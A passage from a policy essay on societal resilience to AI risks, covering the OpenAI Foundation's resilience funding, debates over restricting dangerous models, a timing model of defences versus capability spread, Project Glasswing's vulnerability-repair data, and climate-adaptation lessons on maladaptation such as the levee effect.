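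The trial also shows how easily counting documents can make a company look better than it is. "Risk thresholds" had more matching passages than any other indicator, 25, yet firm commitments to such limits were among the weak points. Simons and colleagues say they measured what Microsoft discloses and could not check what it has put into practice. They suggest that later research test whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. Until then, a high score on either version of the framework is untested against outcomes, as the Global Health Security Index was in 2019.

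The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, finds that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. It also gives a reason to expect too few such efforts. As Simons's group summarises the argument, the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation has an incentive to leave the work to others. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who would make resilience the main approach to AI risk, admit that state capacity is weak.

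### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

Adaptive capacity is especially easy to overestimate when it consists of money that a donor has promised. The largest sum people mention in connection with AI resilience is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI developer OpenAI. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) describes the entire sum as a commitment to resilience.

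However, the $25 billion covers both AI resilience and a programme to cure diseases, according to *Resilience in the age of AI*, a June 2026 statement by Zaremba, the head of the foundation's resilience programme. Zaremba writes that the foundation expects to invest the money "in the years ahead", but does not say how much each programme will get. In March the foundation's chair had given a nearer-term target of at least $1 billion over the following year, divided among disease research, jobs, resilience and community groups (Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

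In June the foundation was still finalising its first resilience grants, worth more than $130 million, or about half a percent of the $25 billion. Other programmes received at least as much attention that year. The foundation announced $100 million of health grants in April, and Sources, a technology newsletter, puts the foundation's programme on the economic effects of AI at $250 million. In September it added more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

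Figures for what the foundation has paid out are harder to find. It gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations in 2025, when it held assets of about $167 billion, according to a tax filing reported by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports, but that total doesn't show how much went to resilience. Spending is clearly accelerating, and a new foundation needs time to hire staff and choose projects.

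Some of the resilience money will also pay for work other than adaptation. The programme has four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. The last includes research on making models behave as people intend, which counts as prevention. The cybersecurity area is closer to the usual meaning of resilience. Zaremba wants to focus on organisations that can't afford advanced defences, where extra money probably does the most good.

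Relying on this source has another weakness, because nearly all of the foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI. A serious AI accident could reduce the value of that stake when society most needed help, much as a cyclone reduces the tax revenue that would pay for better sea walls.

### What would show real capacity

Drills give the most direct evidence of adaptive capacity. A hospital can switch off its main records system on a date its staff don't know in advance and measure how long it takes to restore the backup. The result is more informative if the organisers choose the hospitals at random, because volunteers are likely to be the best prepared. Attackers keep getting better tools, so drills have to use current AI models and be repeated when new ones appear. A failed drill clearly shows that capacity is missing, but a pass is weaker evidence because real attackers can choose their moment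 and strike many hospitals at once.

Ordinary operations can provide data on response times. For software, these data would include how many days pass between a patch's release and its installation, and between a break-in and its discovery. Gandhi's framework already lists the rate at which organisations install patches, and this is one of the framework's better indicators because it draws on such data. The slowest organisations matter more than the average. If 60 percent of clinics install a patch within a day and the rest take 90 days, the median is a day or less, but 40 percent of clinics stay exposed for three months.

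The strongest evidence of adaptation would be a fall in harm per incident, which is close to what Burke and colleagues measured for heat and storms. This is easy to mismeasure because the number of recorded incidents depends on who reports them. Suppose 100 companies each report an attack that cost $1 million. The next year, 100 similar attacks cost $1.1 million each, but a new law also leads companies to report 100 smaller attacks that cost $100,000 each. Average harm falls to $600,000 even though every large attack did more damage. To avoid this error, researchers would have to follow the same kind of attack on the same kind of target, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

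This works for fraud and ordinary hacking, which happen often enough to give a trend. There is no such trend for engineered pandemics. Governments can rehearse parts of the response, for example by timing how quickly a laboratory identifies an unfamiliar virus or measuring how many masks a factory can make in a week. They would still have to guess how those parts would work together, with far less evidence than was available for the 2019 index.

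## Do defences arrive before the capability spreads?

The argument for faster AI progress assumes that working defences will reach most people before attackers strike. For deliberate misuse, whether they do depends on how long only a few people have a new capability and how much defenders can do before it spreads. People who study misuse disagree about both, so they give different advice about restricting AI models.

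### Three positions on misuse

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues for nonproliferation. The three want states to track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, as they would with enriched uranium. They also want developers to guard model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. They therefore suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist's skill. Virologists could still use such a model through its developer after proving who they are.

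Hendrycks and colleagues' main argument is that attackers have the advantage in the two areas that worry them most. A new virus copies itself while researchers look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. The software in power grids and water plants often goes unpatched for years, because operators can't switch the systems off, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technology spread freely where it favours defenders, and they accept that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient.

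Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences belong outside the model. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is planning a sales campaign or a phishing attack. Email filters and browsers that block malicious sites can help regardless of who or what wrote the message. They also think relying on restriction is brittle, because if someone leaks a restricted model, a society with no other protection is exposed all at once.

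Most of the resilience measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and incentives for defenders to adopt AI, would help however AI develops. They admit that one group of measures, which includes open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended this position against the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release. Their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the history of security tools. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders can test their own systems more deeply than outsiders can. Kapoor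 and Narayanan acknowledge that for a short time in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Their explanation of why governments have neglected resilience is a problem for their proposal. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, utilities and hospitals to work together, and they describe American state capacity as "hobbled" by decades of veto points and procedure. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the executive branch can do it alone. They still prefer resilience, and warn that a government that fails to invest in it will later impose harsher and less effective restrictions. But if the government is as slow as they think, it could easily still be preparing when the capability spreads.

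Toner favours limited delays that give society time to build resilience. She calls the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Better forecasting also lengthens this buffer, because preparation can start sooner. Some companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people with the steps in making a bioweapon. During the buffer, governments could teach infrastructure operators about the coming threat, pay for new defensive tools and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this work doesn't involve AI.

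Supporters of adaptation and prevention disagree less in practice than those labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help defenders, and Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely.

### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

Restricting a capability indefinitely is hard because the same level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, as happened with GPT-3's. Researchers find training methods that need less computing, and chip makers sell more computing for the same money. Many groups also publish their code, data and methods, so later developers can avoid repeating their failed experiments.

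These savings multiply. Suppose that each year better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third, and the price of computing falls by a quarter. The capability then costs a quarter as much each year, so one that costs $100 million at first costs $25 million after one year and about $1.6 million after three.

The cost of training the world's best model has meanwhile kept rising, so a government that watches the largest computing clusters can hope to know who is building the most advanced systems. But this monitoring can't for long stop people from reproducing last year's systems. Toner asks readers to imagine a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

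Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply estimates the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at "at most a few months, not years", because of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and paid access to the leading ones. This estimate is a judgment, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Toner uses a more demanding test, whether a capability that once needed a world-class cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip, and writes that this often takes a couple of years. The shorter lag matters more for a criminal group that can rent servers.

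If open-weight models are only a few months behind, most of the buffer has to come from forecasting. A 15-month buffer might consist of 11 months' warning before the first company reaches the capability, then four more months until everyone else does. The buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner gives the example of a new technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

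### A model of the timing

A simple calculation shows when faster progress helps defenders. Start the clock at the forecast, and let B be the buffer in months. Defence takes F months of work that AI cannot shorten, such as passing a law or replacing equipment, and S months of work that it can, such as writing software. If AI progress speeds up k times, and the buffer shrinks in proportion, then

$$\text{unprotected gap} = F + \frac{S}{k} - \frac{B}{k} = F + \frac{S-B}{k}$$

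A positive gap is the number of months that attackers have the capability before the defence is ready. If the gap is negative, the defence is ready first.

With invented values of F = 16, S = 8 and B = 15, the defence takes 24 months at today's speed and the capability spreads after 15, leaving a gap of 9 months. If progress doubles in speed, defenders finish the software in 4 months instead of 8, so the defence takes 20 months. But the capability then spreads after 7.5 months, so the gap widens to 12.5.

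Faster progress narrows the gap only if S is greater than B. For example, with F = 4, S = 20 and B = 15, doubling the speed reduces the gap from 9 months to 6.5. But when S is greater than B, the gap is more than F months at any speed, so in this model faster progress can make a late defence less late but can't make it arrive on time.

Gaps can also overlap. Suppose a new dangerous capability spreads every 12 months and each leaves a gap of 9 months. Society then faces at most one gap at a time, with three months between gaps. At double speed, a new capability spreads every 6 months and each gap lasts 12.5 months, so at least two are always open. Toner is pessimistic about very fast progress partly for this reason, since several new threats could arrive within a few years.

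The result depends on the assumptions, and policy can change some of them. The table changes the first example one step at a time. Gaps are in months.

| Change to the example | Gap at today's speed | Gap at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 12.5 |
| The buffer stays at 15 months however fast AI advances | 9 | 5 |
| Defenders get four months' early access, on top of the buffer | 5 | 8.5 |
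| Defenders do both kinds of work at the same time | 1 | 8.5 |
| AI learns to speed up half of the fixed work | 9 | 8.5 |
| Defenders finish 12 months of fixed work before the forecast | −3 | 0.5 |

Faster progress helps a good deal if the buffer doesn't shrink, as might be the case if a law or a shortage of chips determines when a capability spreads. An extra 3.5 months of early access would also cancel the harm from doubling the speed of progress, and 7 months would cancel it at any speed, but only if no other developer releases a similar model in the meantime.

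The last row describes a society that prepared early and would be ready three months ahead of the attackers. Doubling the speed of progress turns that margin into a two-week gap. Speed affects even a well-prepared society, because the months that AI cannot shorten matter more as everything else gets faster.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

Cybersecurity gives the best evidence so far of how long the different kinds of work take. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The aim is for these defenders to find and repair flaws in important software.

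Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
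| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |
| Users installed the repair | Unknown |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without the outside check, so the flaws at each stage are not all drawn from the stage before. Still, AI found possible flaws far faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and it had confirmed flaws that it did not yet have the capacity to report.

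VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, takes a harsher view of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 4,866 more that maintainers had received, and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total findings grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

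The 217 is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a VulnCheck researcher, notes a dashboard total of 421 repairs in September. By Anthropic's measure, then, maintainers released about 208 more repairs in two months, compared with 15 by the other measure. But the number of flaws reported to them rose from roughly 2,300 to 5,100 over the same period, so even by Anthropic's measure they received more than ten new reports for each new repair.

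The backlog looks more dangerous than it is, because some of the reports are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by November. They judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described a minor one, and they had yet to assess the other nine. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Each false alarm still takes up a maintainer's time. In October curl began handling less serious reports in public, partly so that more people could help.

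Careful checking can raise the share of reported flaws that maintainers fix. The site KIberblick says it runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws and tests every finding before reporting it, and that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 reports. Nobody knows whether it could check tens of thousands of findings with the same care.

Large companies have done much better than volunteers. The ledger leaves out repairs that Glasswing partners make to their own products, so it understates what the project has achieved. In an earlier update, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Hinton, 2026,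 *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

In the timing model, S has become much shorter for a company with its own engineers. For a volunteer project, the same tools may have moved the delay from finding flaws to checking and repairing them.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

By VulnCheck's count, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVEs) passed 100,000 entries for 2026 on 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

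This doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous, because many of the flaws had been there for years, and finding one gives the software's maintainer a chance to fix it. Researchers at Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the networking company Cisco, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If they are right, software could end up safer than it was before. Anthropic, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), makes a similar prediction about software in general, provided people meet the challenge.

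VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4 percent, but because the total number of flaws has doubled, so has the number in use. VulnCheck had recorded 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November. Google also found that exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent (Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Talos estimates less growth, with published flaws up 105 percent in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws up 37 percent, which would mean that the exploited share fell by about a third.

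The ratio could mislead in either direction. Published flaws have multiplied partly because more organisations may now add entries to the catalogue, so Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate the ratio. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws published in October. Likewise, only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release was already being exploited, but Talos counted on the day of the release, before attackers could study it.

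Attackers may be less interested in the flaws that AI finds than in other flaws, at least for now. They have used two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. In July a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's account of fuzzers.

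### How long people take to install repairs

Anthropic warns that its count of repairs doesn't show whether users have installed them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, organisations typically take three months to patch a flaw that attackers are exploiting. Much of this delay comes from work that better AI doesn't automatically speed up. A hospital may have to test a patch with its medical devices and then wait for a night when it can restart its servers.

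Attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. If patching takes three months, it went from typically finishing about 30 days before exploitation to finishing about 10 days after. This comparison is rough because the two companies studied different flaws and may have started the clock at different points. It also uses typical times, while a large share of attacks come much sooner. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

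In November 2026 attackers began using new flaws in OpenEMR, free software for patient records, less than a day after VulnCheck published them on 8 November (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). VulnCheck then set up decoy servers in seven countries, which recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, in which attackers stole database passwords and installed hidden ways back in. OpenEMR's developers estimate that 100,000 medical providers use it, and many clinics have little money or staff for security.

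None of the eight flaws used in these attacks was on the US government's list of exploited flaws by early December. A clinic that patched only the listed flaws would have left all eight unpatched. Talos's figure of 37 percent also leaves out such attacks because it relies on the list.

Governments can shorten the time organisations take to patch their systems. In June 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to decide what to patch first by considering whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the patch and must also check whether someone has already broken in. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also argues for considering exposure and actual attacks as well as severity scores.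 But CISA's rule binds only federal agencies, so private hospitals and water companies can ignore it.

The evidence from 2026 supports Hendrycks and colleagues on infrastructure and Narayanan and Kapoor on well-staffed companies. AI has let everyone find flaws faster, but it has helped most where somebody was ready to act on the results.

### Proofs that rule out flaws in advance

Defenders could avoid part of this race by writing software without the flaw in the first place. Formal verification does this with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. It used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

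In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which programmers use to build larger programs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found. One result shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors, such as writing data outside the space a program has reserved, make up most of the published vulnerabilities (CVEs) on Anthropic's dashboard, so ruling them out would be valuable.

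This is the best example of AI speeding up slow defensive work. The human review that slows Glasswing may also shrink, since a computer can check a proof without an expert. But a proof covers only the stated property. The RISC-V result, for instance, applies to programs that do one thing at a time and does not cover larger inputs. Organisations also have to install the verified version, and those that run ten-year-old software are the least likely to do so.

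### A replacement that was ready

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies had told the US government first, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

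The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. Cryptographers developed these to resist quantum computers, which could one day break older methods. The US standards agency asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. If it had started only after the AI discovery and worked at the same pace, it would not have published them until about 2034.

Defenders therefore started with years of fixed work already done, as in the last row of the timing table. They were lucky as well as careful, because they had prepared for a different threat. They still have to install the new defences. Both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, so installation may take several months even for two of the most technically able organisations in the world. Banks, governments and makers of cheap internet-connected devices will probably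 take longer.

Secrecy gives everyone else some of the time that Toner recommends, but nobody knows how much. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and a third could do the same. If the flaw lets attackers read encrypted messages, switching to new encryption won't protect the messages they have already copied.

### Why biosecurity is slower

In biosecurity, F is large. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Trials, manufacturing and review took almost all of the time in between. An AI system that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved less than a week, though AI might also help run trials and factories.

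DNA synthesis screening is a cheaper defence, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI can improve the comparison, for example by recognising a disguised sequence, and developers could distribute that improvement quickly. But getting every company to screen would take a law. Even if 95 percent of orders go through companies that screen, an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

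Legal progress has been slow and reversible. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to screening rules for researchers with federal funding, but the rules did not cover many other buyers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise or replace the rules.

In 2025, Toner thought that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had just said that its models were close to giving such help. A country that started a 16-month programme of new laws and stockpiles then could have finished it by late 2026, while one that waited for the first attack would still have that work to do.

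Attackers face physical delays too, which is the best reason for hope. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise that a would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from instructions. If this takes A months after the capability spreads, the unprotected gap shrinks by A months, however fast AI advances. In the first example, ten months of laboratory work would turn the 9-month gap into a one-month margin at today's speed, but at double speed a gap of 2.5 months would remain. In the OpenEMR attacks, the attackers' delay was about a day.

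That extra time is worth less if a single successful attack can cause widespread harm. A hospital can restore its records after a break-in, but a contagious virus may spread worldwide before factories have made enough vaccine. Toner's list of preparations therefore includes measures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can start on these before anyone forecasts a particular threat, and starting early is the surest way to deal with work that AI cannot speed up.

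## When does protection create new risk?

Preparing early means building defences before anyone knows exactly what threats they will face. Some will turn out to be useless. Others will leave somebody less safe than before, which climate researchers call maladaptation. The fourth premise of the argument for speed is that maladaptation doesn't happen on a large scale.

### Maladaptation and ordinary failure

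A sea wall is maladaptation if it sends floodwater into the next town or leads people to build homes in a dangerous place. Barnett and O'Neill (2010), in *Maladaptation*, define the term as action meant to reduce vulnerability to climate change that harms other systems, sectors or social groups, or makes them more vulnerable. *The Politics of Maladaptation* uses a wider definition that includes measures that miss their aim, such as a sea wall too low to keep the water out. The narrower definition is more useful for judging the argument for faster AI progress, because it separates defences that can raise total risk from those that only waste money.

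Barnett and O'Neill describe five types of maladaptation, using Melbourne as their example. More than a decade of low rainfall had left the city's reservoirs less than 30 percent full on average, and in 2007 the state government announced a desalination plant and a pipeline to bring water from the north.

| Type of maladaptation | What Barnett and O'Neill expected in Melbourne |
|---|---|
| It increases greenhouse gas emissions | Running the plant would emit over 900,000 tonnes a year |
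| It burdens the most vulnerable people | Water prices would rise by about 11 percent a year until 2013, which would hurt poor households most |
| It costs much more than the alternatives | Recycled wastewater could supply 42 percent more water at 60 percent of the cost |
| It weakens the incentive to adapt | Households that had learned to save water would leave the problem to the government |
| It limits future choices | The city would tie up at least A$4.25 billion in two projects |

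Most measures do some good and some harm. *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation* (Reckien, Magnan and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores them from 1 to 4, where 2 is neutral and lower scores mean a risk of maladaptation. Five of the six criteria are a measure's effects on ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, low-income groups, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. The sixth is whether the measure changes the wider social system or only tackles one risk.

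The 24 kinds of adaptation measure scored 2.3 on average, so by these criteria they did slightly more good than harm. Changing diets and wasting less food scored highest, at 3.2. Insurance scored 1.4, partly because it often excludes poor people. Hard coastal defences such as sea walls scored 1.0, the lowest possible score.

None of the six criteria directly measures how well a defence does its main job. A sea wall could protect a million people from flooding and still score badly because it damages a beach, uses a lot of concrete and mainly benefits rich districts. The scores can help identify side effects, but they can't show whether a measure is worth having.

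### Levees and the people behind them

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off its flood plain. It stops the frequent small floods, so the land behind it seems safe and people build there. A flood too big for the levee then hits more homes than it would have before. Researchers call this the levee effect, or the safe development paradox.

Suppose a river floods 100 houses every ten years, an average of ten houses a year. A levee then stops every flood except one that comes once a century, and the average falls to one house a year. If people build until 500 houses stand behind the levee, the average rises to five. That is still half the original figure, but each flood now hits five times as many houses. Beyond 1,000 houses, the average is higher than it was before the levee.

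*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a disaster of this kind at Char Jabbar in Bangladesh. Many people moved there after engineers built levees in 1964. In 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. The levees can't explain all of those deaths, since the same storm killed hundreds of thousands along the coast.

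The group also compared the two banks of the Jamuna River, only one of which has had a levee since the 1960s. In one pair of districts, population density was rising by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side and by 10 on the other. A record flood in 2017 covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected areas they studied. It killed 3 people per 100,000 in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one.

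The difference in death rates is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on so few deaths. The protected area had about 111,000 people, so its rate amounts to roughly three deaths, compared with one or two across the river. Ferdous and colleagues advise caution, and they also report that protected areas suffered less damage in ordinary years and grew more prosperous, and that flood death rates across Bangladesh have fallen considerably since the 1970s.

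There is better evidence that levees attract building. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined data on thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use records. After a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more on the flood plain behind it than in the surrounding county. The effect later reversed, and the researchers think regulation was the likely reason. Bad rules can also encourage building. In *Unnatural Disaster*, Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explains that once a levee meets the requirements of the national flood insurance programme, flood-plain management no longer applies to the land behind it.

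Some people would be safer without a levee. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a model of the Sny Island levees on the Mississippi, which prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farms. But up to a third of the homes behind them face a higher risk of damage than they would without levees, because a levee failure is so destructive. Nicholas Pinter, who led the study, recommends levees where valuable property is already concentrated and opposes using them to open empty land to developers.

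It is less clear whether a flood plain boundary on a map can have the same effect. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 percent of developed land in the counties studied lies within 250 metres of the official flood plain's edge, where many building restrictions stop. But towns have always grown up near rivers, and between 2001 and 2019 developed land grew by a similar 17 to 20 percent at every distance outside the boundary, so the map may explain little of this pattern.

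### AI defences with one shared weakness

An AI defence could have a levee effect too. A company that trusts an AI system to catch intruders may connect more of its machinery to the internet and let go of the staff who could run it by hand. The company will then lose more when the system misses an intruder.

The danger is greater if everyone buys the same system. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance per year that their defence fails. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail each year and their neighbours can take the patients. If all the hospitals depend on one AI model with one flaw, all 1,000 fail together about once a century and none fail in other years. Both cases average ten failures a year, so an assessor who looked only at averages would miss the added danger.

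In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals, with no attacker involved. This is strong evidence that a shared defence can become a shared point of failure, and there is no obvious reason why AI defences would be exempt. The claim that AI defences will lead organisations to take more risks rests mainly on an analogy with the levee effect. If it is true, the American experience with levees suggests regulating the activities that depend on the defence. For example, a regulator could require hospitals to keep a way of treating patients while their computers are down.

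### Moving the danger to somebody else

Levees also push water onto other people's land. In the UC Davis model, the Sny Island levees raise the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to eight feet.

Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used house prices to estimate the effects of levees that the Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. Protected homes gained 2.8 percent in value on average, or $862 million in total. Unprotected homes nearby lost up to 1.1 percent, or $631 million in total, which offset almost three-quarters of the gain. Both totals are rough because house prices reflect only the risks that buyers know about and leave out benefits to farms and factories.

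In 30 percent of the levee projects, some of the losses fell on a county other than the one protected. A county that counts only the gains to its own residents will want levees that do little good for the region as a whole.

Sea walls can have the same effect on a larger scale. Researchers modelled a wall along the San Jose shoreline of San Francisco Bay and found that, after about 6.5 feet of sea-level rise, it would add $723 million of flood damage elsewhere in the bay during a single high tide (Scientific American's *Walling Off One Coastal Area Can Flood Another*). Stanford University (2021) reports that the damage would reach communities from Redwood City to Napa and Solano counties. Diverting water can also shift risk. Barnett and O'Neill expected Melbourne's pipeline to reduce the flow of the Murray River, already critically short of water.

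When AI protects some targets, attackers may shift to others. If large banks install AI systems that stop most fraud, criminals can turn to credit unions and small shops. Criminologists have studied such displacement for decades and find that it often doesn't happen. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures, such as better locks and lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in about a quarter of the comparisons, and the benefits spread to places without the measures about as often.

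Displacement may be more common online, because a hacker can switch targets in seconds while a burglar has to travel. AI tools that scan thousands of organisations for the weakest one would make switching even easier. This is a reasonable inference from ordinary crime, not a measurement of how attackers respond to AI defences. The kind of defence also matters, because a repair to widely used open-source code, which Project Glasswing aims for, protects everyone who installs it, while a better alarm protects only its owner.

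### Defences that are hard to remove

Heavy rain ended Melbourne's drought in 2010, about two years before builders finished the desalination plant. The city took no regular supply from the plant until 2017, but water customers still had to pay for it.

It can be hard to tell a costly mistake from sensible insurance, though. Santa Barbara, California, built a $34 million desalination plant in 1990 and still hadn't needed its water by 2009. Barnett and O'Neill suspected that the city kept the plant mainly because it had already spent the money. But the city restarted the plant in 2017, after years of severe drought.

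Flood defences can be even harder to abandon. Ferdous and colleagues describe a cycle in which people build a town behind a levee, the town then needs a higher levee, and the higher levee attracts more building. After a few rounds, moving the town or letting the levee decay would be too expensive. CoastAdapt, an Australian guide to adapting to climate change on the coast, therefore suggests measures that would be useful in many possible futures.

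Identity and surveillance systems built in response to AI could become similarly entrenched. To stop criminals from using AI to impersonate people, a government might build a national database of faces and fingerprints. Once banks, clinics and employers depended on it, the database would be difficult to remove, even if newer AI could fool it or a later government used it to track its opponents.

The database would also be a target. In 2015 the US government's personnel agency disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The government had collected those records to protect itself from untrustworthy employees. They included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them as they could a stolen password.

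This is good evidence that security databases create risks of their own. The evidence for lock-in is more mixed. Britain introduced identity cards as a wartime measure in 1939 and kept them for almost seven years after the war ended, but abolished them in 1952.

Fast AI progress makes it more expensive to be locked into a particular defence. A system that takes three years to build and 20 to pay off makes sense against a threat that lasts for decades. If the threat changes every year, the system may be out of date before it is finished. This is another reason to favour preparations that suit many threats, such as stockpiles of masks.

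### What went wrong in adaptation projects

The cases so far concern large works, mostly in rich countries. In *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries*, Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues (2021) reviewed 34 studies of internationally funded adaptation projects. They found that some projects reinforced existing vulnerability, moved it to other people or created new kinds.

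In Malawi, the areas in greatest need received proportionately less adaptation money, partly because donors favoured places that were easy to reach and where they already worked. In Vietnam, dams and forest protection may have reduced flooding in the lowlands, but they cut mountain communities off from land and forest they relied on. In Bangladesh, a project to strengthen coastal defences encouraged people to stay in high-risk areas, much as a levee does. In Colombia, outside funding for water supply crowded out community schemes that had worked better.

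Eriksen and colleagues trace these results to four causes:

- Planners did not understand why people were vulnerable.
- The people affected had too little say in the design.
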